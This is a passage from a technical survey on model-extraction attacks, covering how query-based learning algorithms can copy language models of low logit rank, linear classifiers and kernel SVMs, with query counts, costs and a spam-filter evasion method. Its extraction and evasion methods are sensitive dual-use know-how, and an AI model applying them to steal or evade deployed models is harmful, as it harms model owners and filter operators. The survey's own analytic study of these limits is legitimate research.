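In the example above, the stored prefixes of length 2 could be aa and bb. The next letter is a with probability 0.7 after aa and 0.3 after bb. If the text so far is ab, both weights are 0.5, so the next letter is a with probability 0.5. Suppose the learner draws an a. It multiplies each weight by the stored prefix's probability of a and divides by the overall probability, 0.5, which gives new weights of 0.7 for aaa and 0.3 for bba. If the stored prefixes of length 3 are aaa and bbb, the learner must then rewrite bba in terms of these two, which gives final weights of about 0.77 for aaa and 0.23 for bbb.

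This rewriting can make small errors grow quickly. The learner works with estimates, and unless it keeps the weights bounded at every step, they can grow exponentially with the length of the text. It can bound the weights by replacing each sum with the nearest one that has small weights, but if "nearest" means the smallest total difference in probabilities, the replacement can be twice as far from the truth as the original. An error of one in a million could then reach the maximum possible distance after about 20 tokens.

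Liu and Moitra instead choose the replacement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. If the true distribution is among the permitted sums, this choice never increases the divergence from it. Each token then adds a small error instead of multiplying the existing one. The learner has to solve an optimisation problem for every token it generates, which takes computing time but no queries.

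The theorem covers every distribution of rank S over texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V. With probability at least 1 − ε, the copy is within total variation distance ε of the target. The number of conditional queries and the running time are both polynomial in S, V, T and 1/ε. Unlike the earlier result, it covers every hidden Markov model, whatever its fidelity. The theorem does not give the polynomial's exponents, so an attacker cannot use it to calculate a query budget.

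### Low logit rank in real language models

Modern language models do not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that different prefixes sampled from such a model have likely continuations that hardly overlap. So no row is close to a weighted sum of the others, and the rank is about as large as the number of prefixes.

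In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), the same three researchers had already proposed using logits instead of probabilities. Here, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. Each row of the new matrix again stands for a prefix, and each column stands for some further text and a candidate next token. The entry is that token's logit after the prefix and the further text. The logit rank is the largest rank of any such matrix.

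Taking logarithms can greatly reduce the rank. For example, a model might repeat a 20-bit prompt and get each bit right with probability 0.9. Its probability matrix has rank 2²⁰, or about a million, because no prompt's row is a weighted sum of the others. Its logit matrix for the same prompts has rank 20, because the logit at each position has a fixed magnitude and a sign that depends on one bit of the prompt.

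Golowich and colleagues measured this structure in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their largest matrices combined about 10,000 prefixes with about 10,000 further texts, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each text. They computed the singular values, which are the sizes of a matrix's independent components. The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α).

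If the exponent α is above 1/2, an approximation of fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes. If it is below 1/2, high accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 1/2, such as 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so the architecture alone does not produce the structure. The full matrix is far too large to compute, but the exponent barely changed between matrices of different sizes.

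The researchers also used this structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, then combined the model's logits for those prompts to choose each new token. This worked even when the other prompts were randomly shuffled tokens. Over 15-token continuations, the generated text was closer to the model's real output distribution than text from an earlier training checkpoint. This is not yet a way to copy a model, because the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt to find the weights and query it again for every new token.

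### Learning from logit queries

Golowich and colleagues prove their learning results for logit queries, a more informative kind of query in which the learner sends any sequence of tokens and receives the logits of every possible next token. Their first theorem shows that a target whose logit rank is exactly d can be learned with a number of queries polynomial in d, V, T and 1/ε. Ordinary samples would not be enough for an efficient algorithm, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem.

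Golowich and colleagues then extended the result to models whose logit matrices are only approximately low-rank. As in the Liu–Moitra algorithm, the learner stores a set of prefixes that span the others. But projection by KL divergence is no longer tractable with logits, so the learner solves a linear program that finds bounded weights for all positions in the text at once.

The learner also chooses which continuations to compare as it goes. It samples new texts from the target and checks whether its weighted sums predict the right logits. If it finds an error on a continuation, it adds that continuation to the comparison set and starts again, much as a counterexample enlarges the table in L*. For a target of logit rank d, this can happen only about d times at each position, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the process must end.

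The number of logit queries, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is

T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴.

### Why the guarantee does not reach commercial models

No attacker could make as many queries as this polynomial allows. For texts of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a logit rank of 100 and an error of 0.1, it gives about 8 × 10⁴⁸ queries. Even for a toy model that writes ten bits and has logit rank 10, it gives 1.6 × 10²², which would cost more than a quintillion dollars at the Amazon rate. These are worst-case upper bounds, and an attack on a real model might need far fewer queries. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. The resulting copy had rank 4,000 and produced readable text, though with some nonsensical phrases, such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

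A more basic problem is that real models do not come close to satisfying the theorem's assumption. The theorem guarantees nothing unless the average error of the best rank-d approximation is below d^(−9.5), even before accounting for text length and vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as d^(−0.1) in OLMo2-1b, a 1-billion-parameter model. At rank 100, the theorem requires an error below 10⁻¹⁹, while the measured trend gives about 0.6. The gap widens as the rank increases. At rank 1,000, the required error is below about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, while the trend gives about 0.5. Golowich and colleagues list weakening the requirement as an open problem, and do not know whether the dependence on d can be removed entirely.

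Another obstacle is that some commercial services return sampled text without the full logits. An attacker could estimate the logits from samples, but would need many samples to observe rare tokens. If no logit is larger than λ in absolute value, the number of samples per query grows as e^(2λ) times the size of the vocabulary. For λ = 10, the exponential factor is about 485 million. Some services may let customers raise the temperature, which makes token probabilities more even. If customers can raise it enough to reduce λ to 1, the factor falls to about 7. Without that control, no one knows whether sampled text is enough to learn every model of low logit rank efficiently. The Liu–Moitra algorithm works from samples, but it requires low rank in the probabilities rather than in the logits.

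So far, researchers have used logit structure to extract only part of a commercial model. Golowich and colleagues note that a 2024 attack recovered the last layer of a production language model. The attack relied on the low rank of the logits for a single next token, which follows from how these models compute their output.

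## Synthesized queries: recovering a linear classifier from its labels

Learning theory guarantees that an attacker can extract a linear classifier with a practical number of queries. A linear classifier, or halfspace, labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of d weights. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no label, so the attacker only has to find its direction and can treat w as having length 1. In this section, the server returns only +1 or −1, and the attacker may construct any input. The number of queries needed then grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the weight vectors of the copy and the target.

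### Every query-synthesis learner is an extraction attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues justify the use of active-learning results with a short proof. Suppose a learner constructs its own inputs and, for every function in the hypothesis class, sends at most q queries and outputs a copy with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker runs this learner, forwards each query to the server and passes back the label. The server's function belongs to the class, so the learner's guarantee holds and the procedure is an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence 1 − δ.

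Conversely, an attacker who constructs inputs and sees only labels is a query-synthesis learner, so a lower bound for such learners also applies to such attackers. The proof does not cover learners that need inputs from the target's own data distribution, because the attacker may not have any such inputs.

### Binary search for a threshold

With one feature, the task is to find a threshold. Suppose the target returns +1 for inputs of at least 0.3 and −1 below that, and the attacker knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1. The attacker queries 0.5 and receives +1, then queries 0.25 and receives −1, so the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further query halves the interval. After 13 queries, the midpoint of the interval is within 0.0001 of the threshold. An attacker who sends random inputs learns only from the nearest input on each side of the threshold and needs on the order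 of 10,000 queries for the same precision.

### Cutting the version space in many dimensions

With d features, the possible weight vectors form the surface of a sphere. A query x makes a flat cut through the centre of the sphere, perpendicular to x, and the label shows which side of the cut the target's weights lie on. The version space is the patch of the surface that remains after all the cuts. Ideally, each query would halve the area of this patch, as binary search halves an interval.

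Finding such a query exactly is usually too expensive, because the patch has a complicated shape in high dimensions. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the patch with an ellipsoid and repeat three steps:

1. The learner finds the largest ellipsoid of weight vectors that fits all the answers so far and has its centre on the sphere.
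2. Any input perpendicular to the centre cuts the ellipsoid in half. Among these inputs, the learner chooses the one that cuts across the longest axis.
3. The learner sends this input and adds the label to its list.

The choice of axis matters because a region can have a tiny area and still contain very different weight vectors. Suppose the remaining region is 0.1 long and 0.001 wide. Ten cuts that each halve its width reduce the area by a factor of about 1,000, but two weight vectors at opposite ends are still 0.1 apart.

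Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on random targets with 25, 50 and 75 features. After m queries, the distance between the true and estimated weights was roughly e^(−m/2d), though they did not prove this rate. They compared the method with a form of uncertainty sampling that chooses a random input perpendicular to the current estimate, and so ignores the shape of the region. With 25 features, the method needed less than 3% as many queries to reach a distance of 0.0001.

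### A method with a guaranteed query count

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) proves a bound on the number of queries by splitting the problem into d − 1 two-dimensional searches. If the attacker sets all but two features to zero, the label depends only on the weights of those two features. Binary search can then find the direction of this pair of weights, which is a point on a circle.

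For example, suppose the target's weights are (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). The first search uses only the first two features, whose weights point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of about 53°:

- The query (1, 0) returns +1, so the angle is between −90° and 90°.
- The query (0, 1) returns +1, so the angle is between 0° and 90°.
- The query (−1, 1) returns +1, so the angle is between 45° and 90°.
- A query perpendicular to the direction at 67.5° then narrows the range to between 45° and 67.5°.

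Once the attacker knows this direction precisely enough, the attacker can treat it as a single combined feature. A second search, between the combined feature and the third one, finds the proportions 0.8 and 0.6. The first two weights are therefore 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), and the third is 0.6.

Each search needs log₂(π/η) queries, rounded up, to come within a distance η of the right direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the errors of the separate searches add up to at most 5η(d − 1), so for a final distance of ε, the attacker sets η to ε/(5(d − 1)). With d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, each search takes 24 queries and all 63 take 1,512, which would cost about 15 cents at the Amazon rate. This works every time if the server never returns a wrong label. Because the searches must be more precise as d grows, the total also includes a term of about d log d, which matters little at this size.

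*Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) presents another algorithm with a near-optimal bound that holds on every run, for inputs spread uniformly.

### The lower bound from counting answers

Choosing inputs more cleverly could not reduce the number of queries much further. Each answer has two possible values, so q answers can form at most 2^q sequences. The sequence determines which copy a deterministic attacker outputs, so there are at most 2^q possible copies. The attack succeeds for every target only if every weight vector on the sphere is within ε of at least one of these copies.

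The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions of its own, so halving the radius of a small patch divides its area by about 2^(d−1). The patch within ε of a given copy covers less than a share ε^(d−1) of the whole surface. Covering the surface therefore requires 2^q · ε^(d−1) to be at least 1, which gives

q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε).

For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 63 × 13.29, or about 837 queries. Using the exact area of the patch raises it to about 841. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) expresses the same limit as the number of bits needed to describe a halfspace to within ε, which is on the order of d log(1/ε).

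Random choices barely help the attacker. If the target's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability of success is at most the number of possible copies times the share of the surface each one covers. Accepting a 5% chance of failure therefore lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a query. With 831 queries, ten fewer than the bound, an attacker would succeed on fewer than one target in 1,000.

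### Query counts on trained classifiers

The nine-cent attack described earlier, which used the ellipsoid method on a classifier of handwritten digits, took 900 queries, about 7% more than the lower bound. The rate e^(−m/2d) would predict about 1,180, so that formula is only a rough guide. The realizable PAC rate, leaving out constants, suggests that the same precision would take around two million random queries, which would cost about $200.

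In these runs, the attack stopped when the copy's weights came within the chosen distance of the target's true weights. A real attacker cannot measure this distance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping when the copy had changed little over its most recent updates. The error and the number of queries were similar with both stopping rules.

Computing time was not an obstacle either. The ellipsoid method always finished within two minutes in their experiments. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the method of two-dimensional searches ran about 1,000 times faster than the alternatives, including the ellipsoid method, which has to solve an optimisation problem before every query.

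### Lowd and Meek's line search

Lowd and Meek had already shown in 2005 how to recover the weights of a linear classifier with continuous features. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through:

1. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message, one at a time, to match those of the other message. At some point the label changes, so the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
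2. The attacker uses binary search on that feature to find an input almost exactly on the boundary, then moves the feature one unit away from the boundary. Treating this feature's weight as 1 or −1, the score is now one unit from the threshold.
3. For each other feature, the attacker measures how far it has to move before the label changes. The further it has to move, the smaller the weight.

If the label changes after the second feature moves by 0.25, for instance, its weight is 4 times that of the first. If a third feature has to move by 4, its weight is 0.25 times that of the first. The attacker doesn't know these distances in advance, so the search takes larger and larger steps until the label changes, then narrows down the crossing point by bisection. If the label stays the same even after a very large step in each direction, the attacker records a weight of zero.

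This method needs more queries when the classifier has small weights. Its query count grows as d log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight when the weight vector is scaled to length 1. With a = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is 2.5 times log(1/ε).

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the line search on three data sets and compared it with the two-dimensional searches of Chen and colleagues. The last column below is calculated from the ratios they report.

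| Data set | Line-search queries | Distance reached by line search | Queries for two-dimensional searches to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | about 113 |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | about 295 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | about 717 |

The line search used more queries and produced a worse copy on all three data sets. On the digits, a distance of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of about 39° between the weight vectors, so the two classifiers disagree on 22% of inputs if every direction is equally likely. On the breast-cancer data, the ellipsoid method reached a distance of 0.0001 with 400 queries, less than half as many as the line search used to reach 0.162.

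These figures do not show how many queries the line search would need to produce an equally good copy. In principle, it can reach any precision. For example, estimating every weight to within 1% would reduce the distance to about 0.01. Also, Lowd and Meek only wanted to get messages past a filter, which mainly requires knowing which feature has the most influence relative to its cost.

### Classifiers with an offset

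The halfspaces so far have a boundary through the origin, so inputs x and −x always receive different labels. Many real classifiers add a constant t and return the sign of w·x + t. If the server accepts inputs of any size, the constant adds only one unknown. The attacker can treat t as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and simulate other values of that feature by rescaling the rest of the input. But a server may accept only a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, and then the attacker may struggle to find any input with the rarer label.

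In two dimensions, the rarer label is easy to find. Suppose the inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. A straight line that divides the square leaves at least one corner on each side, so querying the four corners reveals both labels. The attacker can then use binary search to find where the line crosses two of the edges. Locating both crossings to within 0.0001 takes 4 + 13 + 13 = 30 queries in total.

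This works only because the attacker can construct the corners and the points along the edges. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares this attacker with one who can query only points from a fixed pool. If the pool consists of 10,000 points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Finding that point can take nearly 10,000 queries, because each query checks only one point.

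A cube in 64 dimensions has 2⁶⁴ corners, too many to try. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a lower bound of nearly 1/p queries for finding an input with the rarer label, when inputs are confined to a ball and a share p of the ball has that label. The bound holds even when the attacker can construct inputs. For a fraud detector that flags one point in 10,000, this search could take about ten times as many queries as recovering the weights afterwards. An attacker who can tolerate an error above p can skip the search by always predicting the more common label, but that copy would never flag fraud.

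Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, for normally distributed inputs, a small number of random examples from the rarer class reduces the query count to about d times a power of log(1/ε). Spammers usually have such examples, because they know of messages that a filter blocks and ordinary messages that it lets through.

### Kernel support vector machines

A kernel support vector machine can draw a curved boundary. It compares a new input x with stored training examples x₁, …, x_n and computes

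s(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_nK(x, x_n) + b,

where the kernel K measures similarity and the numbers α and b come from training. The label is the sign of s(x). A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

A kernel classifier is equivalent to a linear classifier on a transformed version of the input, but the attacks above do not carry over directly. For the RBF kernel, the transformed input has infinitely many features, so a query count proportional to the number of features would be infinite. Even with finitely many features, the attacker can query only the transformed points that real inputs produce. If the transformation turns x into (x, x²), for example, no input produces (1, 5). Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues overlooked this problem.

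Tramèr and colleagues used a method called adaptive retraining instead. The attacker labels some random inputs, trains a copy, looks for inputs near the boundary between the classes, and trains again with those included. To find these inputs, the attacker searches along lines between inputs with different labels, and each step uses one query.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues moved this search to the attacker's own computer. In their extended version, the attacker first trains a copy on random labelled inputs. In each round, the attacker generates a batch of random candidates, computes s(x) for each with the current copy, sends only the one whose value is closest to zero, and retrains with its label. Computing s(x) on the copy requires no queries, so each round uses only one.

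| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Test accuracy | Extended version: queries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (census records) | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The extended version used between 5 and more than 200 times fewer queries, but its copies were less accurate on three of the four data sets. On the mushroom data, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. Some of the reduction in queries comes from accepting a less accurate copy, and the results do not show how many queries each method needs to reach the same accuracy. On the census data, the extended version produced a more accurate copy with only 48 queries. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, so it is unclear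 how much the attacker learned from those queries.

Both methods assume that the attacker knows the kernel's settings or can find them by trying many combinations. Active learning does not speed up that search. The extended method also has no proven query bound, unlike the methods for halfspaces.

### Why synthesis failed with human labellers

Query synthesis looked promising for neural networks in the early 1990s. Fitting a two-layer network of threshold units to given examples is NP-hard, but Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes Baum's proof that a learner who can also ask queries can learn networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. In their tests, the method also learned much more complicated functions.

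Baum and Lang ran into difficulty in 1992 when they used a person to provide the labels in the handwritten-character experiment mentioned earlier. A learner gains most from inputs near the boundary between two classes, but the closer they are, the more ambiguous they look to a person. If the learner searches between an image of a 3 and an image of a 7, it soon produces blends that are neither, and the person has no correct label to give.

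A prediction service avoids this problem, as noted earlier, and the attacker wants to know its label for a blend even if that label means nothing to a person. The halfspace attacks rely on getting such labels, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that most of their constructed inputs lay very close to the boundary. (This also makes the attacks sensitive to a server that deliberately returns wrong labels there.)

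### Unknown model types and real inputs

The guarantees for halfspaces hold only if the target is a halfspace. Suppose an attacker assumes that a one-feature target has a single threshold, but it returns +1 only between 0.3 and 0.7. The attacker learns that 0 is labelled −1 and 0.5 is labelled +1, then uses binary search to locate the change at 0.3 precisely. Later queries all lie between 0 and 0.5, so none reveals the second change at 0.7. The copy returns +1 for everything above 0.3 and is wrong on 30% of inputs between 0 and 1.

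The attacker may not be able to reuse these answers after realising the mistake, because the queries were chosen to locate a single threshold. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the same concern about an attacker who tries to learn a halfspace when the server uses a decision tree. They consider it unclear how well query synthesis works in such cases.

Even when the attacker has the right class, a small distance between weight vectors does not guarantee correct labels on real inputs. For example, suppose a classifier returns +1 when x₁ is greater than x₂. A copy with weights proportional to (1.01, −0.99) is at a distance of only 0.01 from the target, and disagrees with it on about 0.3% of inputs spread evenly over all directions. But its score is

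1.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + 0.01(x₁ + x₂).

If both features are always close to 1,000 and differ by at most 5, the last term adds about 20 to every score. The copy then returns +1 for every real input and is wrong whenever x₂ is larger than x₁.

Relatively few additional queries can fix this. At a distance of 0.0001, the extra term is about 0.2, so the copy is wrong on about 2% of inputs if the differences are spread evenly between −5 and 5. In two dimensions, the additional precision takes about seven more queries. With 64 features, the lower bound rises by about 209 queries for each tenfold reduction in distance.

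However, the attacker cannot tell how much precision is enough without knowing something about the real inputs. Wang and Dughmi note that if the learner has no samples from the data distribution and no prior knowledge of it, all the real inputs could lie where its queries don't determine the label. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a related result by Eisenberg and Rivest, who proved that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of random examples that PAC learning requires. The d log(1/ε) bound is consistent with this result because it counts labels and measures error by the distance between weight vectors. An attacker who wants a guarantee on real inputs also needs a sample of them, though it may not need labels for the whole sample.

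## Label complexity when queries must come from a data distribution

When an attacker picks queries from a sample of real inputs, error is the probability that the copy and the target disagree on a new input from the same distribution. Label complexity counts only the inputs the attacker sends to the server. Theorists count unlabelled inputs separately because, although these may be easy to obtain, some methods need enormous numbers of them.

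### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

The simplest method with a guarantee comes from a 1994 paper by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, and Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calls it CAL after them. The learner starts with the whole hypothesis class as its version space and receives unlabelled inputs one at a time:

1. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the new input the same label, the learner skips it, because the answer is already certain.
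2. If any two hypotheses disagree, the learner queries the input.
3. The learner removes the hypotheses that the answer contradicts and moves on to the next input.

For example, suppose the target returns +1 for inputs of at least 0.3, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner queries the first input, 0.62, and receives +1, so the threshold is at most 0.62. The next input, 0.85, must also be labeled +1, so the learner skips it. It then queries 0.17 and receives −1, and queries 0.41 and receives +1. Only inputs between 0.17 and 0.41 are now worth a query, so the learner will skip about three-quarters of the inputs that follow.

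The saving grows with the precision required. For an error of at most ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence, a passive learner, which labels every input it draws, needs labels for about 3,700 random inputs. CAL draws the same 3,700 inputs but queries only about 16 of them on average if the threshold is in the middle of the data. An attacker who already holds all 3,700 inputs can sort them and find the threshold by binary search with 12 labels. Constructing inputs instead of drawing them reduces this only slightly, to ten.

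For most classes, the version space is too large to store. Dasgupta describes a learner that avoids storing it by training twice for each new input, once with the input labelled +1 and once with it labelled −1. If both attempts find a hypothesis that fits all the data, then hypotheses in the version space disagree about the input, and the learner queries it. This requires a training method that always finds a hypothesis that fits the data if one exists.

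### The disagreement coefficient

CAL saves labels only if the region of disagreement shrinks as the version space does. The disagreement coefficient θ measures this. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a share r of the inputs, and let DIS(B(r)) be the region where at least two of them disagree. Then θ is the largest value, over all r > 0, of

Pr[DIS(B(r))] / r.

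For thresholds, B(r) contains every threshold separated from the true one by at most a fraction r of the data. The region of disagreement extends this far on both sides, so it covers a fraction 2r of the data and θ = 2. For halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions, with inputs distributed uniformly over all directions, θ grows no faster than √d.

A rough calculation shows how θ determines the number of labels. Suppose every remaining hypothesis is within r of the target. By the passive rate, about d/r random inputs, where d is the VC dimension, are enough to bring them within r/2. CAL queries each of these inputs with a probability of at most θr, so it sends about θd queries. Reaching an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) such halvings, for a total of about

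θ d log(1/ε),

compared with d/ε for passive learning. With d = 64 and θ = 8, and leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes about 3,400 labels instead of 6,400. An error of 0.0001 takes about 6,800 instead of 640,000.

CAL's label complexity includes the factor θ because CAL queries every uncertain input, even when the label would reveal little. More selective methods can avoid this factor for some distributions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite algorithms that need only about d log(1/ε) labels to learn halfspaces when the data follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. This is close to the number of queries needed when inputs can be constructed.

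### Copying a target with the wrong kind of model

These bounds assume that the hypothesis class contains the target. An attacker who copies a decision tree with a linear classifier, or a neural network with one of a different design, usually violates this assumption. Let ν be the share of inputs on which the best hypothesis in the attacker's class disagrees with the target. If ν is above zero, the attacker is in the agnostic case, even though the target is deterministic.

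Repeating a query does not help, because the answer will be the same and the hypothesis class still cannot represent it. If the inputs are continuous, the attacker will almost never draw the same one twice, so details of the target too fine for the class to represent look just like random errors.

CAL can fail permanently in this situation. In an example from Dasgupta's survey, the data form four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the inputs. The target labels the first group −1, the second +1, the left half of the third −1, and everything further right +1. The best threshold lies between the first two groups and is wrong on 2.5% of inputs. But if CAL receives a −1 from the third group before it has queried the second, it discards every threshold further left, including the best one. All the remaining thresholds label the second group −1, so CAL never queries that group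 and ends up with an error of 5%, however many labels it requests.

An agnostic learner therefore has to keep hypotheses that make some mistakes. The DHM algorithm, which Dasgupta describes, keeps every hypothesis whose error on the data so far is within a margin of the lowest. When it skips an input, it adds the input to the training data with the label on which the remaining hypotheses agree. If that label is wrong, the measured error of every remaining hypothesis changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

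| Case | Passive learning | Disagreement-based learning |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | d/ε | θ d log(1/ε) |
| Agnostic | d/ε + dν/ε² | θ (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²) |

In the agnostic row, ε is the error beyond the unavoidable error ν. With d = 64, θ = 8 and ε = 0.001, the realizable bounds are 64,000 labels for passive learning and about 5,100 for active learning. If ν is 0.05, they rise to about 3.3 million and 1.3 million, so active learning reduces the bound by a much smaller factor. No algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² term in general, because for every class of VC dimension d, there is a distribution on which any active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels, which is 160,000 here.

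An attacker may have little reason to seek such precision. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the ν²/ε² term by 100 but only lowers the copy's total disagreement with the target from 6% to 5.1%. A richer class could reduce ν, but it would have a larger d.

Because of the factor θ, it was unclear until recently whether active learning always helps in the agnostic case. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that active learning cannot, in general, significantly outperform passive learning when the labels may follow any pattern. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025), Hanneke found an algorithm whose leading term has no factor of θ. For every hypothesis class, that term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. In the example above, it falls from about 3.2 million to the order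 of 160,000. The number of labels still grows as 1/ε², so the algorithm does not achieve the exponential saving of the realizable case.

Dasgupta also tested DHM on two overlapping groups of points with ten features, for which the best linear classifier had an error of 5%. The learner queried fewer than 70 of 500 inputs, and its first 50 labels gave an error that passive learning reached only after about 500 labels. Active learning gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. The test used an ideal margin, calculated from the best classifier's errors on the data, which a real learner would not know. Margins from theory are often so loose that the learner queries far too many inputs.

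### Small regions that remove the advantage

Even in the realizable case, an active learner needs about as many labels as a passive one for some targets. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) considers functions that return +1 inside one interval and −1 everywhere else. If the line is divided into 1,000 intervals, each containing 0.1% of the data, and the target returns +1 on only one of them, a query that returns −1 rules out only one candidate. The learner must therefore try about 500 intervals to have an even chance of finding the right one. The number of labels needed to reach error ε is on the order of 1/ε, as in passive learning.

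The disagreement coefficient θ reflects this difficulty. If the target interval contains a share p of the data, then for any r slightly above p, B(r) includes tiny intervals in every part of the line. The hypotheses in B(r) therefore disagree everywhere, so θ is at least 1/p.

A large interval is much easier to learn. If it contains 10% of the data, random queries find it after ten attempts on average. Two binary searches then locate its ends to within a total error of 0.001, bringing the total to about 30 labels. The label complexity therefore depends on the target as well as its class, and an attacker may not know in advance whether the interval is large or small.

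*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) generalises the hard case with the star number, the size of the largest set of points on which some function in the class can have any single label changed by switching to another function in the class that agrees on the rest. For thresholds it is 2, because only the points on either side of the cut can change separately. For intervals it is infinite, because however many points are labelled −1, a narrow enough interval can change any one of them to +1 without changing the others. The star number equals the largest value that θ can take over all targets and data distributions.

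### Would constructed queries help?

Constructing inputs would not help the attacker find the small interval if the data are spread evenly along the line, because there would still be 1,000 equally plausible places to search. Constructed inputs help when querying a point outside the hidden region reveals something about it.

In Dasgupta's second example, the data lie on a circle and a straight line cuts off a small slice. An attacker limited to points on the circle needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as in the similar example from Wang and Dughmi. An attacker who can query anywhere in the plane needs far fewer. Far from the circle, about half of all directions lie on each side of the line, so both labels are easy to find. Binary search over these directions then finds the direction from the circle's centre to the slice. Ten such queries are enough to find a point inside a slice that contains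 0.1% of the data, and further binary searches locate the slice's two ends.

This attack fails if the server rejects inputs far outside the normal range. An attacker who cannot construct such inputs could instead wait for them to appear in the data. Dasgupta shows that if a fraction τ of the data lies where the hard targets are easy to tell apart, the attacker still needs only about log(1/ε) labels, but must collect on the order of 1/τ unlabelled inputs to find enough useful ones.

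Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when this substitution is possible for halfspaces. For a boundary through the origin, the data must meet two conditions:

- **No concentration on a boundary.** Every flat surface through the origin has probability zero. Otherwise a slight tilt of the target could change the labels of many inputs at once.
- **No missing directions.** Every range of directions, or the range directly opposite, has some probability of producing an input.

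If both conditions hold, about d log³ d · log(d/(εδ)) labels are enough, where 1 − δ is the confidence. The learner replaces each constructed query with a real input in nearly the same direction, or with one in nearly the opposite direction and reverses the answer. This gives the right label unless the intended query is very close to the boundary, and Sharma adapts an existing algorithm to tolerate errors there. If either condition fails, then for some data distributions the learner must request on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data, whereas a learner that can construct its queries needs only about log(1/ε).

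Using fewer labels can require many more unlabelled inputs. With three or more features, for any number of inputs the attacker plans to collect, some distribution meets both conditions and still requires on the order of 1/ε labels. For normally distributed inputs and halfspaces with an offset, Sharma cites a lower bound of about d/(ε log m) labels for a pool of m inputs. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, a pool of a million inputs could reduce the d/ε labels of passive learning by a factor of at most 14. Reducing the number of labels to about d log(1/ε) would require a pool that grows exponentially with 1/ε. These results concern the number of labels and inputs, and do not show that the computation is practical.

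### Importance-weighted active learning

Disagreement-based methods have other practical problems. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, note that the agnostic versions typically have to go through the hypothesis class one by one, which is usually impossible. They replace the strict choice between querying and skipping with a probability:

1. For each new input, the learner chooses a probability p, which is higher when the remaining hypotheses differ more on that input.
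2. The learner queries the input with probability p and otherwise skips it.
3. If it queries the input, it adds the answer to the training data with a weight of 1/p.

A queried input that had a 10% chance of being queried counts ten times, which makes up for similar inputs that the learner skipped. So on average, a hypothesis's weighted error equals its error on all the inputs, including the skipped ones. If the query probability p never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner eventually finds the best hypothesis in the class, whether or not the class contains the target. In the four-group example, the learner would keep receiving occasional labels from the second group and so correct its mistake.

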